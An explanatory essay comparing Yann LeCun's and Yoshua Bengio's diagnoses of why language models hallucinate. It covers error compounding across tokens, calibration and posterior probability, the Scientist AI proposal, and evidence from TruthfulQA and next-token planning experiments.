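# Why language models hallucinate: a flaw of architecture or a lack of calibrated belief

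## What hallucination is and what the two diagnoses claim

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn, and the model could have replied "I don't know" each time.

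Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), explain such errors differently. LeCun, a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, blames the way language models work, producing text piece by piece with no model of the world behind it. Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, blames their training goal, which is to imitate what people assert rather than to report how probable a claim is. If LeCun is right, no amount of further training will make today's models reliable, and the field needs a different kind of system. Developers could keep their current networks under Bengio's diagnosis, but would have to train them toward a different goal.

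### From a body of text to a wrong date

A language model is a neural network that reads and produces text in tokens. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of one. The name DEEPSEEK can reach a model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model never receives the letters one by one. Kalai and colleagues connect this with another error they recorded, in which DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in the name in ten trials.

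Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. In autoregressive generation, the system answers a question by picking one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the computation on the longer text. For the birthday, the model might produce "15", then a hyphen, then "06". When it computes the month, its input includes the "15" as well as the question, and no step in the procedure removes a token already added. The amount of computation per token is also fixed, as LeCun pointed out in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A plain model can do more computation on a hard question only by writing more tokens.

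The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) puts a typical body of text at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the texts *x* in the collection, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text. A text therefore adds more to the average when the model treats it as unlikely. The formula does not include truth, so an obituary with the right birthday gets no more weight than a web page with the wrong one.

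This stage produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun describes the usual methods: experts write answers for the model to learn from, people rate its outputs, and a computer can check outputs that are programs or proofs. Further training then makes the outputs that scored well more probable. Developers can also use post-training to teach abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 had gone through both stages when it gave its three dates instead of abstaining.

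### Three kinds of hallucination

The birthday is an isolated wrong fact. The answer is a few tokens long, and it is right or wrong as a whole.

Longer answers can fail in another way, by drifting, when an early error leads to more errors. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001; one placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007. If a user had asked for a full page on his career instead, a biography that began with a Harvard doctorate might well have gone on to describe a Harvard supervisor and Harvard colleagues, with each sentence consistent with the one before it but further from the facts of his life.

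A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. If someone pastes in a biography that states Kalai's birthday and the model still answers 15 June, missing information cannot be the explanation, because the birthday was in the prompt. Researchers often call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Contradicting the biography is an intrinsic error, while the original birthday error is extrinsic. Most drift is also extrinsic, but it can be intrinsic when a long summary contradicts the document it summarizes.

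The three need separate treatment because a cause that explains one may not explain another. Errors have little chance to accumulate in an answer of five characters. Ignorance easily explains the birthday but doesn't explain the contradicted biography. The measured rate of one kind is also poor evidence about the others.

### World models, posteriors and calibration

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change that a system can use to predict consequences. LeCun defines it more narrowly, as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), an account of his April 2026 lecture. The prediction need not cover every detail. Someone who knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall and probably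 break has a useful model without knowing where each shard will land. LeCun also allows for models without actions, such as those astronomers use to predict the paths of planets, which they cannot move.

It is unclear how much a world model in this sense would help with a birthday. It could rule out some dates, since a man who completed a doctorate in 2001 was not born in 1995. But understanding people, objects and time gives a system no reason to choose 15 June over 16 June. To avoid guessing, the system needs either a record of the date or some sense that it has no record.

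The idea of a posterior makes that sense exact. A posterior is the probability a claim should have, given prior assumptions and all the evidence. If births fall evenly over a year of 365 days, then with no other evidence "Kalai's birthday is 15 October" should have a probability of 1 in 365, or about 0.3%. If the only evidence is that the birthday falls between September and November, the probability rises to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%, and the probability of 15 June drops to zero. A reliable biography that states the date would raise the probability of the correct date to nearly 100%. The evidence that DeepSeek-V3 appears to have had did not justify stating any single date as fact.

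Answer calibration means that when a model gives answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* of them are right. For example, if a calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, about eight should be right. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, so a serious test needs hundreds of questions.

Calibration is a different thing from knowledge. A model that gave every day of the year a probability of 0.3% would be well calibrated about Kalai's birthday and would know nothing about it. Such a model is still much safer to use than one that answers "15-06", because the user can see that there is nothing to rely on. (Distribution calibration, which compares how often a model generates certain texts with how often they occur in its training data, is a separate property in spite of the name.)

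### The two diagnoses

LeCun blames the architecture for two reasons. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) writes that language models have "limited knowledge of the underlying reality" and cannot plan their answers. People learn most of what they know about the physical world as infants, by watching, and hardly anyone writes it down, so a model that learns only from text can write fluently about things it does not understand. The second reason is error compounding, the claim that a small chance of error at each token makes a long answer almost certain to go wrong. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, concludes that such models "cannot be made factual" without a major redesign. In the redesign he proposes, a system would learn a world model from video and other sensory data. To answer a question, it would search abstract representations of possible answers, guided by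 an energy function that scores how poorly each one fits the question. It would then turn the representation with the lowest score into text.

LeCun's emphasis has changed. In the slides for the Brown lecture, he leaves out the compounding formula and bases his case on what language models cannot do in the physical world. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports from a July conference that he still considers large language models a dead end. AMI Labs, which he co-founded, presents world models as the way to build systems for industry, robotics and healthcare, where reliability matters most.

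Bengio places the fault in the training objective. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that a language model returns what a person would say, which need not be true. His remedy, which he calls Scientist AI, is a network trained to take a statement and return the posterior probability that it is true. Almost all of the training text would enter as communication acts, which record that a source said something, separately from whether it is true. A small set of well-established statements, such as proved theorems and observed scientific data, would enter as facts. The network would then have to explain why people said what they said, using latent variables, which are quantities it must infer because nobody observes them directly. One of these would be whether the claim is true. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answer is. Bengio says the architecture can stay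 the same because only the objective and the handling of the data change.

Bengio is mainly concerned with the safety of powerful AI and calls the missing property honesty, but his argument applies directly to hallucination. Most written replies to "When is his birthday?" give a date, because people who don't know tend not to reply. A model that imitates these replies well will therefore give a date too, whether or not it has learned the right one. Without that information, a system trained to estimate the posterior would give a date such as 15 June a probability near 0.3%, and the user would see that number.

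### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts lead to different expectations on four points that experiments can address.

| Question | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Must error grow with the length of an answer? | Yes, as long as the model generates autoregressively | No; an answer goes wrong where its claims lack support |
| Can a model of unchanged architecture become reliable? | No | Yes |
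| Do models hold usable uncertainty that they fail to report? | Little; judging one's own predictions is a task for future systems | Probably, since ordinary training never asks for it |
| Is a new training objective enough? | No; answers must come from search with a world model | Nearly; the data must also keep assertions apart from facts |

On length, everyone accepts that a page with fifty claims is more likely to contain a mistake than a line with one. LeCun makes the much stronger claim that an answer's chance of being correct falls exponentially with its length, and that extra training repairs this only for the kinds of question it happens to cover. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them.

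Neither LeCun nor Bengio explicitly predicts whether language models have uncertainty that they don't report. LeCun tells Manyika that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are, which suggests he thinks present ones have little of this ability. Bengio's complaint is about what a user can ask of a language model, and it leaves open what the network contains. But he expects the same networks, trained on nearly the same text, to produce probabilities that statements are true, which would be surprising if ordinary training left no trace of those probabilities. Some early evidence supports him. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

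Both diagnoses can be partly right, and the examples from Kalai's paper support different ones. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK looks like a fault in how the model represents and processes its input. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the name letter by letter and counts correctly. That fits LeCun's view that a system should work on an answer before giving it. But R1 reasons autoregressively and does better by producing more tokens, which is a difficulty for the argument that errors compound with each token. The birthday error seems to fit Bengio's diagnosis. Deliberation can't recover a date that the training text never supplied, so the useful response is to report a low probability or abstain. A drifting biography may involve both faults, since a system that had put a low probability on the Harvard doctorate would have had less reason to base later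 claims about the person's career on it.

The two remedies overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours describes Bengio's predictor as building a world model internally, and Bengio agrees. LeCun's designs include latent variables that represent several possible outcomes and allow a system to quantify its uncertainty about them. The main disagreement is over probability. LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy functions, while Bengio wants the network to output a probability. An energy function ranks candidate answers but does not give the probability that the best one is right. Energies can be converted into probabilities using the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution, which LeCun refers to. In that formula, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is proportional to exp(−β*F*(*x*, *y*)), where *F* is the energy and β a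 positive constant. The conversion matters in the birthday example because, if all 365 dates fit the question equally badly, a search for the lowest energy still returns one of them, unless the system also checks how low that energy is and declines to answer when it is not low enough.

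## The argument that errors compound token by token

Error compounding is the more precise of LeCun's two reasons for blaming the architecture, because it can be written as one line of algebra that makes its assumptions explicit. His other reason, that language models have no adequate model of the world, has no formula and applies to answers of any length. LeCun usually presents the two together, but neither implies the other. Errors would still accumulate in a system with an excellent world model if it wrote token by token and could never correct itself, and a system without this problem could still be wrong about the world in its first word.

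### LeCun's statements from 2022 to 2026

Miranda traces the compounding argument to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out his alternative to language models. The argument drew wide discussion after March 2023, when the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness hosted a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, meaning a connection between words and what a system perceives. LeCun argued that they do, and his slides also called autoregressive models "doomed" because errors compound.

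A year later, LeCun (2024) put the two claims on separate slides in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*. On the compounding slide, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

LeCun has been less absolute elsewhere. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes on a May 2023 lecture, he allowed that a planner on top of a language model could solve the problem, as could a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That is a large concession, since a chain of thought is itself autoregressive text. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he called the independence of errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* By September 2025, his slides included this caveat. The trade publication PPC Land quotes the formula from a New York University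 seminar with the words "assuming independence of errors" beside it, and with the same conclusion as before.

LeCun's latest arguments draw on the physical world. In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he accepted that token prediction works for language, because a vocabulary is finite, but said it fails for video, where the possible futures are endless. Talking to Manyika in 2026, he named three limitations of language models: nobody can predict every detail of a noisy world, the models have no world model to plan with, and post-training never covers the endless supply of unusual questions. He did not list compounding errors, but that argument still matters for hallucination because it is the only part of his case that gives a numerical prediction about text.

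### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model is partway through an answer and everything so far is correct. Let *e* be the probability that the next token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. LeCun draws this set as a small tree inside the much larger tree of all possible token sequences, so a correct answer can have many wordings. The first token stays inside the small tree with probability 1 − *e*. If the second token carries the same risk, both stay inside with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*). For an answer of *n* tokens, the result is

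*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* = 0.001, or one error per thousand tokens, a ten-token answer is right 99% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Half of all answers contain an error by about 693 tokens (ln 2 divided by *e*, for small *e*), which is roughly a page of English. Training that halves *e* only doubles that length. To have a 90% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error, a model would need an error rate of about one in 9,500.

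The formula assumes that errors are independent, so each token carries the same risk whatever came before it. It also assumes that the model cannot repair an error in what it writes later.

The algebra does not require errors to be independent. The chance of producing *n* tokens without an error is always (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where each *e* is the risk of an error at that token given that all the earlier ones were right. If these risks are equal, the result is LeCun's formula. If they vary, the decline is still exponential as long as their average does not shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show how the risk changes with length, not just that errors are dependent.

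### When the risk varies from token to token

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one such pattern. Most tokens carry almost no risk, because grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. After "He was born in the United", few continuations are plausible. The risk sits in a small number *k* of key tokens, where the text commits itself to something. With an error rate *e*₁ at key tokens and a much lower rate *e*₂ at the rest,

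*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 2% chance of error, and no errors occur elsewhere, it has a 67% chance of being right. A uniform error rate with the same average, 0.04% per token, also gives 67%. If the answer grows to 5,000 tokens but still has only 20 key tokens, its chance of being right stays at 67%, whereas the uniform rate predicts 14%.

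The exponential decline then depends on whether the number of key tokens grows with the length of the text. It may not grow if the text only explains one point in more words. In a biography, each new paragraph brings new dates, places and names, so *k* grows roughly in step with *n* and the decline returns. LeCun can fairly answer that biographies are the sort of text people worry about. But on this account length makes errors more likely only by adding claims, and a human biographer with a fixed error rate per claim faces the same decline.

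Dependence between errors can also make them more likely than LeCun's formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) gives a simple approximation in which every earlier error stays in the text and raises the risk at later steps. If *q* is the probability that a step fails when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* measures the influence of earlier errors, the risk at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹. With *q* = 0.1% and *c* = 0.01, the risk at step 200 is about 0.7%, seven times the starting value. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit *c* to any model, so it shows only that whether dependence raises or lowers the risk is an open question.

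*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum discussion of the 2023 slides, has an example of the same mechanism. A commenter, Razied, had asked ChatGPT to play chess and write commentary on the game. At some point ChatGPT would write that the queen had been captured when it had not. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model was now continuing a text unlike those it had learned from. It treated the false capture as true, and its later moves became nonsensical.

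Razied adds a mathematical version of the argument. If a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human text by any fixed amount per token, the model's texts become exponentially less probable as human texts as they get longer. The mathematics is sound, but this probability has little to do with whether the texts are true. If a model's only fault were writing "however" slightly too often, its texts would still become exponentially less probable with length, while every statement in them stayed true. The post's author similarly replies that what matters is whether each continuation makes sense, and that the probability of the whole sequence is a poor guide to that.

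The last digit of 35 × 47 is the last digit of 5 × 7, so it doesn't depend on the other digits of the answer. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that models predict such last digits more accurately and more confidently when the preceding digits are right. This supports LeCun's argument, since a wrong digit does harm even where it should be irrelevant. But it also implies that the network distinguishes to some degree between correct and incorrect beginnings, which a system would need to do to repair its own errors.

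### When later text can repair an error

Suppose that at each step, an answer on the correct path leaves it with probability 0.01, and an answer off the path returns with probability 0.1. If *s* is the share of answers on the path now, the share after one more step is 0.99*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). The share stops changing when departures equal returns, so 0.01*s* = 0.1(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.1/0.11, or about 91%.

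| Steps | Chance of no error so far | Chance of being on the correct path now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Both columns describe the same process. Over 1,000 steps, it leaves the path about nine times and stays away for ten steps on average. Whether that counts as failure depends on the task. A calculation with an error in line 4 that is corrected in line 6 still ends with the correct result, but a biography that falsely gives its subject a Harvard doctorate misinforms the reader even if everything after that is accurate.

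LeCun's own slides point to a paper that contains this model, *Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They studied how language models handle problems with many dependent steps, such as long multiplication. They prove that if a model leaves the valid states with probability ε and returns with probability *c*, the long-run share of valid states is *c*/(*c* + ε). That share is zero only if *c* is zero, whereas LeCun's formula always goes to zero.

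They nevertheless draw a pessimistic conclusion, which is LeCun's best reply on whether errors get repaired. They take *c* to be the chance of reaching the right result by luck after a wrong input. If a step has 1,000 possible results and errors are spread evenly over them, *c* is about a thousandth of ε. The long-run share of valid states is then 1 in 1,001. This seems right for a multiplication program that carries a wrong digit forward and never rechecks it.

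But a model that rereads its text can recover from errors more often than chance would predict. Sawtell-Rickson gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". It continued by objecting that this was untrue and named Facebook instead. On other attempts, it continued as though Zuckerberg ran some other technology company. This anecdote doesn't establish how large *c* is in general, but it does show that *c* can exceed the chance level. Miranda suggests adding a verifier, such as a proof checker, that rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again. The useful comparison would then be between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, rather than between autoregressive and energy-based models. However, a proof checker can't verify facts such as a person's birthday.

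LeCun's defenders also draw on research on imitation. A program that learns to drive only from recordings of good drivers never sees how to steer back from the edge of the road. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace the compounding argument to work of this kind from 2006 and 2010. Razied argues that language models would likewise need examples of their own mistakes with corrections to stay on course, and that the collection would have to be many times larger than the internet. However, Razied also says that the autoregressive part is not the cause, since a model with enough such examples would remain stable. In this form, the argument is mainly about training data rather than architecture. Reinforcement learning also lets a model practise on its own outputs, so developers do not have to collect every mistake in advance.

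Part of the dispute is about the word "correct". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026) measures the distance between a model's text and a reference so that later tokens can never undo an earlier error. LeCun's tree can be read the same way. If the small tree holds only texts with no false statements, leaving it is permanent by definition. If it holds every text that reaches the right conclusion, a text can contain an error that the model later corrects and still be in the tree. In that case *e* covers only errors the model does not recover from, which are rarer, perhaps much rarer. An estimate of *e* that counts every error does not fit a formula that assumes the model never recovers from one.

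Sawtell-Rickson points out that the same algebra applies to LeCun's alternative, because a world model that predicts each state from the last also makes errors that accumulate. The Harvard slides suggest an answer with the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. A planner would first decide to get to the airport and catch a plane, and only later work out how to leave the building. Because the abstract plan has few steps, it has few chances to go wrong. A planner that acts in the world can also observe the result and plan again. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on recovering from errors, which the formula assumes language models cannot do.

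### What a next-token predictor can express

A more basic objection is that generating text one token at a time does not force *e* above zero. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that, as a result, for every distribution over sequences there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. If a biographer wrote only true pages, in many different wordings, some next-token predictor would generate exactly those pages, with the same frequencies, and make no errors. Errors must therefore come from what a particular model has failed to learn or cannot compute.

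LeCun's best reply is that such a predictor may exist but be infeasible to compute. In an energy-based model, for example, the probability of a complete text *x* is proportional to exp(−*E*(*x*)), where *E*(*x*) is the text's energy. Finding the right probability for the next token means adding up exp(−*E*(*x*)) over every possible way of finishing the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens still to come after the next one, that sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms for each candidate token.

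*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (November 2026) explains that an autoregressive model learns to estimate this sum directly. In this view, the two kinds of model are different parameterisations of the same thing. Autoregressive training maximises the likelihood of the data exactly, and the model can generate text without computing an intractable sum. But it does without the global energy, a single score for a whole answer. It must also capture all the relevant consequences of a token in one estimate, before any of the later text exists.

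That estimate can take a lot of computation. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, note that developers could train an energy-based model and then distil it into an autoregressive one, but they cite a warning that the result may need to be much slower or much larger. So the chain rule refutes the claim that autoregressive models can't be factual in principle, but not the claim that making them factual may take much more computation or a much larger model. LeCun has also conceded part of this point. He told Manyika that producing a probability distribution over the next word is easy, because the number of words is finite. That is true, but making the distribution accurate is difficult when the right word depends on something far ahead in the text.

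### When training fails before generation begins

The compounding argument assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor that occasionally slips. Bachmann and Nagarajan question this. They distinguish generation, in which the model predicts each token from its own earlier output, from teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which it predicts each token from the true preceding text. If a model has learned well and only slips while generating, a program that checks its steps and backtracks could correct the answer. That program wouldn't help if teacher forcing never taught the model the right first step.

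Bachmann and Nagarajan's test is a simple puzzle. A graph has a central node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and the node at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the centre to that node. The easy method is to start from the end node and follow the connections back, since only one path leads to the centre. They trained models on up to 200,000 such graphs and tested them on new graphs of exactly the same shape.

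The models fitted the training examples perfectly but failed the test. Their accuracy was no better than choosing an arm at random, about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. This happened with a small transformer (the standard language-model architecture), the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

Teacher forcing explains the result. During training the model is given the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by looking up what comes after the current one, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first node after the centre requires planning, and once the model has learned the cheat, that single token is too weak a signal for it to learn to plan. When the researchers started the trained models on a random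 arm, the models followed it to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

In this case the error comes at the first choice, and every later step continues faithfully from it, which is nearly the opposite of a small, constant risk per token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the two problems can combine, when an early decision that the model never learned sets off a cascade of further errors.

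The remedies Bachmann and Nagarajan tried make it harder for LeCun to take the experiment as support, although it does show models that cannot plan an answer. When they reversed the target, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the centre, the same architectures learned the task while still generating one token at a time. They also hid the true path during training and made the model predict all of it at once. That worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. The experiment establishes that next-token training can fail on a task the architecture is capable of learning, but the puzzle is artificial and the models are small by current standards, so we can't infer how often this happens in ordinary text.

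### Answers one token long

Suppose someone asks a model for the month of Adam Kalai's birthday and it answers "June", which is probably one token. With *n* = 1, LeCun's formula reduces to 1 − *e*, which only restates that the model is wrong with probability *e*. If the answer is wrong, no earlier error in it could have caused the mistake.

The formula also fits the full dates in Kalai's test poorly. If each date had five tokens and *e* were 0.001, the model would get a date right 99.5% of the time, and it would get three in a row wrong about once in eight million tries. The risk of error at the day and month tokens must have been far higher than 0.001, and compounding doesn't explain why.

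The claim about world models, then, has to explain the errors in short answers. It does so fairly well when the information is available and the model fails to use it. In the path puzzle, the prompt contained everything needed, and a system that searched possible paths before answering would have found the right one. LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" contains no search. He added that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, and he no longer counts these as pure language models.

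Wrong birthdays are harder for LeCun to explain. He could point to unusual questions that post-training doesn't cover, where a model that had seemed clever suddenly produces nonsense. He could also repeat his claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language represents our perceptions only very approximately. But text can state a date of birth about as well as it can state any fact, and a model that lacks the date would not learn it by watching video.

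*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) rejects the choice between language models and world models, and treats the former as a degenerate special case of the latter. On this view, language models have a poor world model, and experiments on their internal states can show how poor it is. Even a much better world model would not solve the birthday problem, because nothing in LeCun's definition of a world model lets a system detect that a record is missing.

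## The argument that models imitate assertions and do not report beliefs

Bengio's diagnosis explains DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates more easily than LeCun's does. In 2023, Bengio's account of what was wrong with language models was close to LeCun's, and he reached his present diagnosis over about three years.

### How Bengio's diagnosis changed

In 2023, Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, complained that in language models "the world model and the inference machine are one and the same". They used "inference machine" to mean the part of a system that works out answers from the world model. In their example, the board game Go, a good world model is small because the game has only a few rules, but playing at champion level takes a very large network because those rules have so many consequences. When a single network does both jobs, it has to be large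 enough for good inference, and that size allows it to learn an overcomplicated world model that fits the training data but fails on new cases. Bengio and Hu doubted that further scaling would fix this.

Bengio and Hu's remedy was to separate the two parts and train the inference machine on questions put to the world model. Only computing power limits the supply of such questions, so the inference machine could grow very large without overfitting. They suggested that the world model might be an energy-based model, which is similar to LeCun's design. The main difference is that they wanted a network that learns to find good answers quickly, while LeCun wants the system to search for an answer to each new question.

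About two months later, Bengio's emphasis had begun to shift. In *AI Scientists* (May 2023), he still described two networks, but he now warned that ordinary training can leave a network relying on only one of the many theories that fit its data. In a later post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he admired how well language models learn complex probability distributions but objected to their training objective, "because it gives rise to confidently wrong answers". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raised the same worry about single theories in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal at length and keeps the world model separate from the inference machine.

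By 2026, Bengio no longer objected to the architecture. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put both fast intuition and slow reasoning inside one predictor, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that transformers, or whatever architecture works best, would be fine. He wants to change the objective and the format of the data.

Bengio seldom uses the word "hallucination". He and Hu wrote of "factual errors", the 2025 paper refers to overconfident predictions, and the 2026 paper refers to "confident falsehoods". In *AI Scientists*, however, he expected better approximations to Bayesian inference to eliminate hallucination. His main worry is a powerful system that is too sure an action is harmless, and his wording reflects this. Such a system might report a 1% chance of harm when the evidence supports 30%. It would be dangerously overconfident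 without having stated a false fact. His arguments therefore have to be checked separately against cases like the birthday.

### When several explanations fit the data

The 2025 argument about overconfidence can be illustrated with two explanations that fit the data equally well, one giving an action a 90% chance of causing harm and the other 10%. Someone who averages over both, as Bayesian inference requires, reports 50%. But ordinary training scores a network only on how well it fits the data, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a network can score just as well by putting all its belief in one explanation. It would then report 90% or 10%, depending on accidents of training. More data may not help, because several theories of cause and effect can fit even unlimited observations if nobody can run the experiment that would separate them. Bengio gives the example of moving the sun to see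 what happens.

Similarly, if the training text never gives Kalai's birthday, two settings of a network's adjustable numbers might predict the whole text equally well, though one continues "Kalai's birthday is" with 15 June and the other with 3 July. A third setting that spreads its probability over the whole year would have no advantage under the training objective.

This shows that ordinary training permits overconfidence, not that it causes it. The setting that spreads its probability fits the training text equally well, so training could just as easily produce it. Pretraining also penalises false certainty wherever the text supplies an answer. If two continuations are equally likely and a model gives one 99% and the other 1%, its average loss on new text is about 2.31, against 0.69 for a model that gives each 50%. The good calibration of the GPT-4 base model on multiple-choice questions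 is consistent with this penalty. The argument matters most for rare facts and unprecedented situations, on which the training text gives little feedback.

A network trained only on thermometer readings could settle on one of two equally good explanations of the weather, so settling on one explanation does not depend on imitation. Bengio's claim that language models repeat what people say is a separate one, about what text records.

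### From what people wrote to a confident guess

If the sentence "The Earth is flat" appears in the training text, that shows only that somebody wrote it, and pretraining makes the network assign the sentence a higher probability in that context. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a language model's probabilities describe which tokens are likely to follow, not whether a claim is true. When a user asks a question, the model therefore answers roughly as a person would in that setting. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares such a system to an actor who imitates people, and his proposed alternative to a psychologist who tries to explain them.

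Asking the model to tell the truth does not solve this problem. The 2025 paper considers the instruction "only make true statements". People who receive that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, so a good predictor of human text should still assign some probability to false statements after it.

Imitating people can lead a model to state falsehoods when the people were wrong, and also when they were right but knew things the model hasn't learned. Suppose expert writers answer 100 questions about the birthdays of scientists. They know all 100 dates, so they never write "I don't know". A model trained on such texts has learned only 60 of the dates, but it has learned the style perfectly because the style is always the same. Imitating that style requires giving a date every time, so the model guesses confidently on as many as 40 questions. If it has no information about any of those 40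 dates, the chance that all its guesses are wrong is about 90%. Its accuracy is then 60%, while its wording would lead a reader to expect nearly 100%. With yes-or-no questions, about 20 of the 40 guesses would be right, and a reader would find the problem harder to notice.

The figure is "up to" 40 because real text is less uniform and some experts hedge. Copying their hedges helps only if the imitator hedges on questions it can't answer. If the experts could not answer ten of the questions and said so, a perfect imitator would also decline about ten times, on questions that look hard for an expert. Even if all ten were among the 40 the imitator doesn't know, it would still guess at the other 30.

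The network's probabilities may be correct. For a birthday absent from its training data, it could give every date a probability of 1 in 365, which is what the evidence supports. When the system picks one date and writes it down, readers cannot see that uncertainty, because the sentence looks exactly like the 60 correct ones. Developers could show users the token probabilities, but these combine uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, "15 June" and "June 15th" make the same claim and divide its probability between them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system to estimate the probability of an event separately from the probability of any sentence that describes it.

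### Learning falsehoods from people

Other researchers had reached parts of this diagnosis by 2021. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied what happens when the people a model imitates are wrong. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), which was wrong because GPT-3 had failed to learn multiplication. A model that predicts text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more popular misconceptions.

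TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. These scores count "I don't know" as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

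Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Odd phrasing could also explain the results. Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the rest might have been worded in ways that happened to confuse it. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, though nobody had used them to select questions. Lin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out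 subtler weaknesses related to meaning, but they have good evidence that the models were repeating misconceptions.

Changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-3's truthfulness but not on the share of its answers that were both true and informative. The truthful prompt mostly made the model more non-committal. One would expect this from an imitator, because a prompt can change the kind of writer it imitates but can't give it that writer's knowledge.

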